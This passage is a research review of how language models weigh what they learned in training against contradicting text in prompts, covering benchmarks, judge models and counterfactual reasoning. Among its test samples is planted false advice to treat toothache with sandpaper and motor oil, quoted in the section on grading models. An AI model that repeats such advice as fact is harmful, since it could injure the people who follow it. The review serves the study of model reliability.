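These results are weaker evidence about resistance to contradiction than they seem. Each name appears in only 6 of the 600 statements. If six false sentences about Poland each scored 0.56 and the other 594 statements had no effect, Poland's susceptibility would be about 0.006 nats. The average therefore largely reflects how much statements about other people and places affect the answer. The researchers also examined only the first token of each answer, to save computation.

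### How sure the model is and how far off the text is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed the answers given in documents by varying amounts. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight, significant or comical variants. Unlike most earlier experiments, theirs included many questions where the model was wrong and the unaltered document could correct it.

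| Model | Model right, document wrong: kept its answer | Model right, document wrong: took the document's | Model wrong, document right: took the document's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

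Claude Opus and GPT-4o, both 2024 models, accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted errors about twice as often as Claude Opus. So a model can resist false documents without becoming worse at learning from true ones.

The further a document's value was from the correct one, the less often models adopted it. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o first answered 20 mg, then correctly changed to 30 mg when the document gave that value. It rejected 3, 12 and 300 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the correct maximum. A moderate overdose could therefore do more harm than an absurd one, because the model is more likely to accept it.

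Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they had given their own a high probability. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship for each model and subject area, and the slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45. Even at the steepest slope, raising a model's confidence from 0% to 100% would lower acceptance by only 45 percentage points, a much gentler fall than in the Bayesian examples above.

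The models could have made better use of that confidence. Wu and colleagues took the probability the model gave its answer without the document and the probability it gave its answer with it, ranked each against other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But it also kept a wrong answer against a right document more often, 8.5% of the time instead of 2.1%.

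Some of the benchmark's reference answers look wrong, so a value's distance from the reference answer may not be its distance from the truth. One gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would mean an average speed of about 730 km/h. When the prompt gave a time ten times as long, which was closer to a possible time, GPT-4o accepted it.

The probability of an answer partly reflects its wording, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured strength of memory by how consistently the model answered. They asked each question in seven wordings and scored the spread of the answers with an entropy like the one described earlier, but with its sign reversed. The score is 0 if all seven answers agree and about −0.41 if one differs. Their strongest category starts at −0.25, so it contains only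 facts for which all seven answers agreed.

Each model then saw a short statement supporting a different answer and chose between the two answers and "uncertain". Every model kept its own answer more often when its memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept it on almost half of the Natural Questions items, which mostly concern well-known subjects. This limits Xie and colleagues' finding that models nearly always accept coherent evidence, because their figures came from PopQA, where many subjects are obscure. In Li's experiment, several paraphrases of a statement also persuaded models more than repeating it word for word or adding details.

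### Facts that change

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models accept a new answer less readily when a fact changes often, although a sensible model should accept it more readily, as with the football champions. The study took questions from PopQA and counted how often editors had changed each answer in Wikidata. Facts with no edits were static, and facts with more than one were temporal. A third group came from disputes between editors on controversial Wikipedia pages. Each question came with a Wikipedia extract containing either the original answer or a similar one in its place.

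The table shows how often a model switched to the extract's answer after giving a different one without it.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

In her lecture, Augenstein, who worked on the study, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent sign that a model will resist, ahead of popularity. The regressions support this less firmly. They put all the predictors on a common scale, so their coefficients can be compared. In Llama-2, the coefficient was −0.08 for edits and −0.05 for the answer's popularity. In Qwen2, they were −0.07 and −0.06. In Mistral, the coefficient for popularity was slightly larger in size, at −0.06 against −0.05 for edits. All the predictors together explained only 12% to 20% of the variation.

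It is also doubtful that this was resistance. Without an extract, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so they usually had no correct stored answer for an extract to contradict. Llama-2's persuasion rate was 17.5 points lower on temporal facts than on static ones, but the share of questions on which it kept its original answer was only 3.2 points higher. Most of the difference must come from other outcomes, mainly answers that matched neither the original nor the extract, possibly because extracts about changeable facts, such as a footballer's team, tend to name several candidates.

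*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that prompts generally override changeable facts more easily than permanent ones, as one would expect. The study used only facts that a model answered perfectly and with high confidence. Each prompt contained "Imagine that", a new version of the fact, and the question. Llama-2 adopted the new answer for 72.5% of changeable facts and 56.6% of permanent facts with a single answer. Changeable facts were the easiest to update in four of the six models and close to the easiest in a fifth. The original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, adopting the new answer for 58.8% of changeable facts and 71.8% of permanent ones with a single answer. The overall pattern mostly held among frequently mentioned subjects, so how often a subject is mentioned doesn't fully explain it.

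*MuLan* is the better test of whether models give up changeable knowledge more easily, because it tested models on facts they had learned. But its prompts use "imagine that", which introduces a supposition a model should accept for any fact, so the results don't show how models respond to being told that a fact has changed.

### Five models and 450 facts

Jeripity Venkata's May 2026 experiment tests popularity, changeability and prior commitment together, on more recent models. Its 450 PopQA questions are split into three equal groups by the subject's monthly page views: up to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 or more. For each question, a program randomly picked a wrong answer of the same type and put it into a plain sentence.

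There were four conditions. The first was the question alone, and the second put the false sentence before it. The third also reminded the model of its earlier answer. The fourth presented that answer as the model's own turn in a conversation, followed by a message stating that a new source disagreed, giving the false sentence and repeating the question. The table shows how often models followed the false sentence.

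| Model | Sentence alone: least popular | Sentence alone: most popular | After own answer: least popular | After own answer: middle | After own answer: most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
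| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

These rates account for the overall drops mentioned earlier, from 99.1% to 85.1% for Claude and from 98.4% to 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The simple reminder had much less effect, with Claude at 94.2% and GPT-5.5 at 98.2%. The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 follows the sentence on the best-known facts after committing to an answer, but that is the rate for the least-known facts. The correct rate for the best-known facts is 71.0%.

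Jeripity Venkata used logistic regression to measure the effect of popularity without dividing the questions into groups. This method predicts the odds of an outcome, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model follows the sentence 95% of the time, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19. The regression estimates the factor by which the odds change as page views rise. Its coefficient is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of page views, or each 2.7-fold rise in page views.

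Claude's coefficient was −0.39, so a tenfold rise in page views multiplies its odds of following the prompt by about 0.41. This lowers the odds from 19 to 7.7, and the rate of following from 95% to about 89%. Another tenfold rise lowers the rate to 76%. The five models' coefficients ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, and all were statistically significant.

Gemini has the largest coefficient, −0.50, although its rates hardly differ between groups. Odds exaggerate small differences near 100%, so a drop from 98% to 95% cuts them from 49 to 19. Gemini's estimate is also very uncertain, and its effect was no longer significant when Jeripity Venkata treated replies that gave neither answer as a separate outcome. The effect of popularity is well supported for the other four models.

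### Edits and implausible answers

Jeripity Venkata also tested the claim about changeability by counting the Wikidata edits to each of the 450 subjects. The counts had no correlation with page views (−0.002). In a regression that included both, across all five models, page views strongly predicted resistance, while the coefficient for edits was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

This doesn't refute *DYNAMICQA*, because Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to the particular fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry. Many edits to the entry for Rand Paul, an American senator, don't show whether the name of his father has ever changed. Most of the questions were also about permanent facts, such as who directed a film. So it is safe to conclude only that, for stable facts, the number of edits to an entry doesn't help predict whether a model will keep its answer.

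The false answers are a bigger problem. Drawing them at random produced some so absurd that a model can reject them without being sure of the right answer. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as Rand Paul's father. Another named John Farrow, a film director from the mid-twentieth century, as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008.

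Jeripity Venkata looked at the 60 questions on which Llama 4 had rejected the sentence when it stood alone. Llama had known the answer to most of them, and a minority had impossible rivals. Removing all 60 weakened the link between popularity and following after commitment from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it remained significant. Since this also removed cases of real resistance, the true strength for Llama is probably between these two values.

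Removing absurd answers wouldn't fully separate popularity from plausibility, though. A model has learned a lot about a famous person, which helps it reject many random answers. It may have learned almost nothing about an obscure person, so it has little basis for rejecting most names. Part of the popularity effect may therefore come from related knowledge rather than a stronger memory of the answer itself. *ClashEval* is a useful complement because it controls the size of the error.

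### What an earlier answer adds

Once a model has answered a question, its next response can depend on that answer as well as on what it learned in training. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy, and then asked for a final choice. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was replaced by "xx" and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible.

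Gemma's training was the same in both cases, so the visible text caused the difference. Part of the drop in Jeripity Venkata's results after a model commits to an answer is therefore probably due to the model sticking to text it can see, which it would also do with a confident wrong answer. Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian reasoner and found that it gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supporting advice. So a model can stick to its visible answer and still overreact to disagreement.

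The earlier reply was visible for every question, so its presence can't easily explain why famous facts resisted more. But the study included questions that a model had first got wrong, so on an obscure film, switching to the stated answer may have meant giving up a guess. GPT-5.5 first answered 62% of the 450 questions correctly, Claude 52% and DeepSeek 40%. With the simple reminder, Llama followed the sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

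### The three regimes

Jeripity Venkata proposes that the literature seems contradictory because researchers have studied three situations without distinguishing them. When the model has only one text to consider, the text's quality determines whether the model follows it. When the model also considers its own answer, the strength of its memory determines which one it follows. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction determines the choice.

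For the last situation, the study gave 100 of the questions with two instructions. When told to use only the document, every model followed the false sentence on essentially every question. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so it changed both the task and how reliable the source appeared. Llama's rate still depended on the subject's popularity, falling from 55.9% on the least popular subjects to 27.3% on the most popular.

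This is one independent researcher's synthesis, and only parts of it come from new data. The experiment never varied the quality of the text, so the claim about single texts rests on the uneven comparison between Longpre's and Xie's studies discussed earlier. One of the four contradictions the synthesis sets out to resolve is between Xie's paper and a 2024 work, but the reference list gives both the same identifier. Xie's paper itself reports both results, that models readily accept one text and that they are biased when given two.

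The boundaries between the situations also look less sharp than in the scheme. When given the sentence alone, Llama followed it on 94.7% of the least popular facts and 72.0% of the most popular, although under the scheme memory shouldn't matter much in that situation. Wu and colleagues found that confidence mattered with a single document, and Li and colleagues found the same with a single statement. Fouilhé and colleagues found the frequency effect with a single false sentence in 17 of 31 models.

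A simpler reading is that memory, the text and the instruction all affect the answer at once, and that a strong enough effect from one hides the others. If popularity affected Claude as much when the sentence stood alone as it did after Claude had committed to an answer, a tenfold rise in page views would lower its rate from 99% to 97.6%, a difference of about two questions in a group of 150. A flat result near 100% can't rule out an effect of that size, though the drop from 100% to 98.7% across the whole range suggests that popularity has a weaker effect when the sentence stands alone. The scheme is still useful as a warning against comparing percentages from different designs.

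### Popularity against coherence

When a prompt contains a single text that directly answers the question, most recent chat models are influenced more by the text's form than by how well known the fact is. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed a bare sentence at least 96% of the time in every popularity group. Adding a supporting passage also had a more consistent effect than frequency across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested.

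Popularity matters more when the stored answer is also in the prompt, either in a supporting passage or in the model's own earlier reply. In that case, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence about 24 points less often on the most popular subjects than on the least popular, and Xie's GPT-4 results show the same tendency. The extra text seems to reinforce the stored answer, which the model favours most on subjects it has learned well.

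Li's results are the main exception, because GPT-4 kept so many of its answers when a single clear statement contradicted them. The answer options may explain some of this, since they included the answer the model had learned. Xie's models also saw such options, but they usually changed their answers when given longer passages, mostly about more obscure subjects. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to give the same models a bare sentence, a swapped passage and a written passage for each fact, using facts of varying popularity and equally believable false answers.

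## The same conflict under different instructions

The experiments so far varied the passage, the fact or the model, but most of them set the same task of answering a question with a text in view. Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task. A contradiction may do no harm when a model only has to copy a sentence, but lead to a wrong answer when the model has to rely on what it knows.

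### One fact, five tasks

The researchers took questions with at least two acceptable answers each from two existing collections, and first determined each model's own answer. In the Phobos example, a model that attributes the grooves to boulders reads a supporting passage that gives the same explanation, a plausible one that attributes them to Mars's gravity, or an implausible one that attributes them to the dance party. The supporting and plausible passages came with the questions, and GPT-4o rewrote the supporting ones to make the implausible ones.

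The table shows the five tasks and the correct response to each when a passage describes the party.

| Task | Instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about the party |
| Text only | Answer strictly from the passage | The party |
| Own knowledge | Ignore everything supplied and answer from your own belief | Boulders |
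| Both sources | Combine your knowledge with a passage that may be unreliable | Boulders and the party, as rival answers |
| Two passages | Answer from two passages, one for each side | Boulders and the party, as rival answers |

In every task except copying, models could choose one or more of four options. Contradictions made little difference to copying, probably because a model can copy a sentence without judging whether it is true. Some models copied implausible sentences slightly better than ordinary ones.

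### Plausible and implausible contradictions

In the own-knowledge task, GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly. All the open-weight models showed the same order. The last column of the table shows how many points each model lost in the text-only task when an implausible passage replaced a supporting one.

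| Model | Own knowledge: supporting passage | Own knowledge: plausible contradiction | Own knowledge: implausible contradiction | Text only: points lost on implausible passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% | about 31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 36 |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% | 21 |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% | 2 |
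| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% | 27 |

Sun and colleagues say GPT-5.2's 31-point loss was the largest in the text-only task, but by their own figures both Qwen models lost more. Their broader point still holds, because when the passage was absurd, a recent commercial model often failed to follow explicit instructions to use only that passage.

GPT-5.2's errors make sense if the model always combines both sources into one judgment and the instruction only changes how much weight each gets. A plausible passage would then pull the answer away from stored knowledge even when the model should ignore the passage, and an absurd passage would have less influence even when the model should follow it. Not all the text-only results fit this account, because plausible contradictions did more damage than implausible ones in Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B.

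The own-knowledge score counts only the answer the model held beforehand as correct, so it measures whether the model followed the instruction, not whether its answer was true. Many of the plausible contradictions may be true, since the questions have more than one acceptable answer. The instruction is also slightly ambiguous, because a person who reads a convincing article and is then asked to answer from their own belief might reasonably give the belief they have now. But GPT-5.2 was also told to ignore everything in the prompt, so this ambiguity excuses only some of its switches.

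Models missed some questions even with a supporting passage, so Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the questions each model got right with that passage. The published scores for this subset seem to be running averages across the kinds of passage, because several are 50, 33.3 and 25, which is what a perfect score followed by three zeros would give. Undoing the averaging gives Qwen2.5-7B about 51% on plausible contradictions and 60% on implausible ones in the own-knowledge task, close to its main results.

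Models did worst when they had to report both answers. With a plausible contradiction, none of the five open-weight models picked exactly the two correct options more than 2.1% of the time in the both-sources task, or more than 10.2% with two passages. This is hard to see in the headline scores because they use F1, which gives 67% for naming just one of two right answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% and 66.6% with two passages, no higher than if it had always named just one right answer. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to point out that its sources disagree, although picking two options in a multiple-choice test may be harder than mentioning a disagreement in prose.

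### Why repetition can match an explanation

Sun and colleagues then strengthened the plausible contradictions in two ways. In one version, a language model rewrote the passage to explain why the passage's answer was right. For example, one tested model had learned that most people in the village of Kodimunai fished for a living, and the explanation was that better education and links to nearby cities had moved them into computing, medicine and trade. In the other version, the researchers repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the rewritten one.

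The explanations increased reliance on the passage whether or not the task called for it. Qwen2.5-14B's text-only score rose from 70.2% to 85.5%, while its own-knowledge score fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repetition improved text-only answers about as much as an explanation did, and sometimes more, but it lowered own-knowledge scores less.

Repeating a passage adds no evidence, but a model that has to answer from the text can give the text's answer in place of its own without treating the passage as true. Repetition probably helps with this by encouraging copying, as it seemed to in the Pythia tests. An explanation supplies reasons, which matter more when the model is judging what is true, and that may be why explanations did more harm in the own-knowledge task. Unlike a repeated passage, the Kodimunai explanation also puts the model's own answer back into the prompt, because it mentions the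 village's history of fishing.

The errors support the idea that models partly choose whichever answer appears more often. In the two-passage task, repetition lowered the number of errors, but the share of errors in which the model gave only the contrary answer rose from 23% to 48%. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect from single sentences. In one of its tests, a true sentence in the prompt lowered every model's accuracy and a false one lowered it further, from 79.4% to 22.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Even a model's own earlier response lowered accuracy, so the effect can't depend only on how convincing the text is.

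### Models that grade other models

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers against a reference answer. This is a text-only task, because the judge should accept whatever the reference supports. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. If graders would agree 40% of the time by chance, these values correspond to 94% and 87% agreement, a difference of about three answers out of 50. That is too few to measure the bias precisely, so the individual disagreements are more informative.

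In one of them, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "yes". The passage recommended honey with vinegar, and polishing the decayed tooth with sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil. The model under test repeated this advice, including the statement that most causes of sudden tooth pain can be dealt with at home. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the methods were dangerous, although its instructions told it not to check facts and to assume the reference was right. A model should normally object to such advice, but here GPT-4o recorded a reading error that the model under test hadn't made.

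*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on a much larger scale. It replaced reference answers with wrong ones and gave each judge one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the reference. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself believed, which is good evidence that stored knowledge caused the loss. Famous replacement names also caused bigger losses than obscure ones, as they did in the test that named Beijing as another country's capital.

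Sun and colleagues worry that stronger models will make worse judges, since GPT-5.2 lost the most in their own-knowledge task. But judging is closer to the text-only task, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in Lee's main test. Reasoning seems to help, since Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions with random replacements and its reasoning version lost 13.8. Size alone didn't help, as some larger Qwen models lost more than smaller ones.

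Changing GPT-4o's prompt helped less. More forceful instructions cut its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points when the replacements were random, though it reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 when they were plausible. Writing out its reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to reject an absurd reference.

### A user and a document that disagree

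A chat assistant with a search tool has to weigh the user's claims as well as the documents it finds. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen3 families on 1,221 common-sense questions and 1,319 school maths problems, all multiple choice. Each question appeared in 13 versions. One had no claim, four had a right or wrong claim from either a user or a document, and eight had one claim from each, covering every combination of right and wrong in both orders. For a question about where you would find a revolving door used for security, the claims might be "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is department store, documents say".

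They estimated how much a correct claim from the user or the document raised the odds of a right answer. The document had the larger effect in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The ratio of the user's effect to the document's averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. Post-training increased the document's relative influence, lowering this ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3.

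The wording may explain part of this preference. In the common-sense questions, users "think", "suppose" or "assume", while documents mostly "state", "note" or "indicate", so the user usually sounds less certain. When the researchers put the claims into fuller sentences about the question, the ratio rose to 0.97 on the common-sense questions and 0.99 on the maths problems, so the two sources had almost equal influence.

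The order of the claims mattered more than the type of source. On the common-sense questions, the user's median share of influence was 29.1% and the document's was 21.7% when the user's claim came last. When the document's claim came last, the user's share was 19.9% and the document's was 35.8%.

Most models were bad at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones. When a model's own answer was right and a single source asserted a wrong one, the model kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set. When the model was wrong and the source was right, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. The test was hard because the wrong claim was always the incorrect option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Models should keep their right answers more often when the wrong claim is chosen at random.

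### Recasting a passage as someone's opinion

In an early attempt to make models follow their context, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reworded the prompt instead of adding an instruction to follow the passage. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, they put the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that people answer factual questions from memory, but have to read what Bob said to know what he thinks.

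The table shows the memorization ratio of a GPT-3.5 model on Natural Questions passages with swapped answers. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage.

| Prompt | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% |
| Question ends "based on the given text" | 16.6% |
| Instruction to read the text | 17.7% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion and the instruction | 9.1% |
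| The same, with worked examples of swapped passages | 3.0% |

One passage replaced Lady Gaga with an artist called Bosco as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga", but switched to "Bosco" when the question asked for Bob's opinion. The passage still mentioned Lady Gaga's album *Joanne*, so this swap also left clues to the old answer.

The method works partly by asking the model to report what Bob said, which makes "Bosco" the right answer whatever the model has learned. So the lower ratio doesn't show that the model treated the passage as more reliable. The prompt is useful for summarising a document, but using it to check one is risky, because an application that removes Bob from the final answer would present his opinion as fact. The effect also varied by task. When models had to identify how two people or organisations in a passage were related,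 asking for Bob's opinion lowered the ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

### How far instructions can select the source

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer", and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them under opposite instructions. In one prompt, they told the models to use what they knew about Mandarin and ignore any new rule. In another, they told the models to use the new meaning even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin. The models used the new meaning 59.7% of the time under the first instruction and 84.5% under the second. The instruction therefore changed the answer in only about a quarter of cases, and seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time when told to ignore it.

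Other features of the prompt had effects of similar size. Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered use of the new meaning from 75.1% to 57.3% across all the instructions. Repeating the definition up to five times in a row didn't consistently increase its use, unlike Sun's repeated passages. But when the prompt told models to ignore the new meaning, they still used it 77.8% of the time if one copy of the definition came before the task and another after the sentence to translate, compared with 61.9% if both copies were in the middle. Repetition may matter less than having the text close to where the model starts its answer.

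Some models obey the instruction once they can reason. When told to ignore the new meaning, GPT-5.5 used it 29.1% of the time without reasoning and 0% of the time with it. Under the other four prompts, it still used the new meaning over 99% of the time with reasoning on. But reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's use of the new meaning across all the prompts from 56.7% to 98.6%, and with reasoning both Qwen3 models used it almost every time, even when told to ignore it. Whether an instruction can control which source a model uses therefore depends heavily on the model. This agrees with the wide range that Jeripity Venkata found when models had to use their own knowledge.

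More forceful wording isn't a reliable substitute. Sun and colleagues tested instructions worded with "Try to", neutrally, and with "You MUST strictly and exclusively" on two small models. In the own-knowledge task with plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B's score rose only from 18.5% with the weakest wording to 23.1% with the strongest. Across all tasks, the strongest wording lowered OLMo2-7B's average from 45.2% to 30.8%.

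Li and colleagues had more success when they told a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to use only its internal knowledge and completely ignore any statements. The model kept its right answers against wrong claims 56.5% of the time, up from 45.3%. It remained just as willing to accept correct claims, which they note as an advantage, but it couldn't have accepted them if it had ignored all statements as instructed. The instruction seems to have made the model more sceptical of claims without stopping it from using them.

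This may be partly because any text in the prompt affects the answer, even if it is irrelevant. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which, over 60% of the time, six models disregarded an answer they had learned when a passage preceded the question, even an irrelevant one. Wu and colleagues therefore advise leaving out a dictionary entry that is known to be unsuitable, which is more reliable than including it and telling the model to ignore it. This works for developers who control what goes into the prompt and know which parts are wrong, but it doesn't help when a user has pasted in an article with one false claim and needs the model to use the rest.

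## Reasoning from a premise the model knows to be false

Someone who asks a "what if" question supposes the premise without claiming it is true, so the model only has to work out what follows. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy.

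The prompt doesn't include the Eiffel Tower's location, so the model has to keep using the fact that the tower is in Paris while setting aside the fact that Paris is in France. It learned both facts in training, probably from many of the same texts. In most of the earlier experiments, a model could copy the answer from the prompt without determining which of its other knowledge still applied.

A model can fail in two ways. It can ignore the premise and answer "France", or it can over-apply the premise and give "Italy" as the location of the Brandenburg Gate. The Eiffel Tower question detects only the first failure, because the prompt names Italy and a model can answer correctly by copying it. The earlier question about which currency Parisians would have used in 1990 is a stricter test, since "lira" doesn't appear in the prompt. A good test includes questions that a model can't answer by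 copying and questions that the premise doesn't affect.

### Vegetarian cats

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested five models that predate ChatGPT on sentences from a psychology study of how people read about imaginary situations, and on 10,720 more generated from templates. A typical item supposes that cats are vegetarians, then says that families feed their cats either "cabbages" or "fish". The test measured which ending each model gave a higher probability.

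The table shows how often each model preferred the vegetarian ending on the generated items. In the third column, the text supposes that cats are vegetarians but then continues with "In reality", so "fish" is correct.

| Model | Cats supposed to be vegetarians | Cats described as carnivores | Supposition, then "In reality" | No first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 2.5% | 28.0% | 14.7% |
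| MPNet | 66.9% | 15.6% | 58.1% | 36.6% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 26.5% | 57.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 29.5% | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 14.3% | 39.4% | 35.2% |

The four weaker models chose "cabbages" about as often after "In reality" as under the supposition, so they were probably reacting to the nearby word "vegetarians". GPT-3 mostly returned to "fish". On the psychologists' own items, however, its preference for the vegetarian ending fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%, which seems to be four items out of 32.

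GPT-3 was also sensitive to word association. In another test, the researchers replaced the cats with "pets", so the model had no stored fact to use. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so the ending should be fish, while the ending after "Because the pets are vegetarians" should be cabbages. GPT-3 chose fish 47.6% of the time after "if" and 32.2% after "because", a larger difference than in any other model. But when the researchers added that the pets loved vegetables "rather than meat", GPT-3 chose fish more often even in the "because" version, where the rate rose from 27.3% to 47.0%. The added words should have made fish less likely, but they put "meat" close to the ending.

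Li and colleagues conclude that models were better at setting aside facts they knew well. They compared each model's preference between the two endings with and without the supposition, and found correlations of 0.61 to 0.91. The paper's wording suggests that they subtracted the score for "fish" from the score for "cabbages" in both cases. If so, the positive correlations point to the opposite conclusion, because the more a model favoured "fish" without the supposition, the more it still favoured "fish" with it. The comparison between models gives some support to their conclusion, because GPT-3 had the strongest knowledge of what cats eat and also overrode it most often. The other four models don't show this pattern.

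### Premises about causes

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about causes. In each prompt, they told it to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes a third. The premise could reinforce or contradict what the model had learned, add something new, or be irrelevant.

The table gives approximate accuracy when GPT-4o reasoned step by step, before and after fine-tuning on 160 worked examples. Guessing would score 50%.

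| Premise | Example | Question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | over 95% | near 100% |
| Adds | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% | 75% |
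| Irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | 75% | 90% |

When the premise contradicted what GPT-4o had learned, its answers switched between the learned facts and the stated ones. Irrelevant premises, such as a sentence about heart attacks paired with a question about flooding, also caused errors. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was about 85% with reinforcing premises and 65% with irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o with all four kinds of premise, but it made the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

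### Do the contradiction questions have one right answer?

The result for contradicting premises is reliable only if the answer key is. In the cactus example, neither answer shows whether the model used the premise. The intended answer appears to be "yes", because under the premise rain expands the desert, and deserts have cacti. But a model could accept the premise and still answer "no", since many deserts have no native cacti, or ignore the premise and answer "yes", since some rain helps cacti grow.

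The wording of the prompts adds to the problem. They ask whether one event "logically" causes another, which a strict reader could take to mean that the link must follow from the premise alone. Only the direct prompt invites the model to go beyond what it has been told. A careful model might therefore answer "no" more often when it reasons step by step, because the prompt doesn't state the link.

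A language model generated the chains of events. It was instructed to create contradictions by writing the opposite of an expected effect, such as cancer leading to a longer life, and separately to extend chains with ordinary effects. Adding ordinary links doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose that obesity causes weight loss, and that weight loss is good for the heart. The chain implies that obesity is good for the heart, but someone could reasonably reply that a person who is still obese has a strained heart, whatever happens later.

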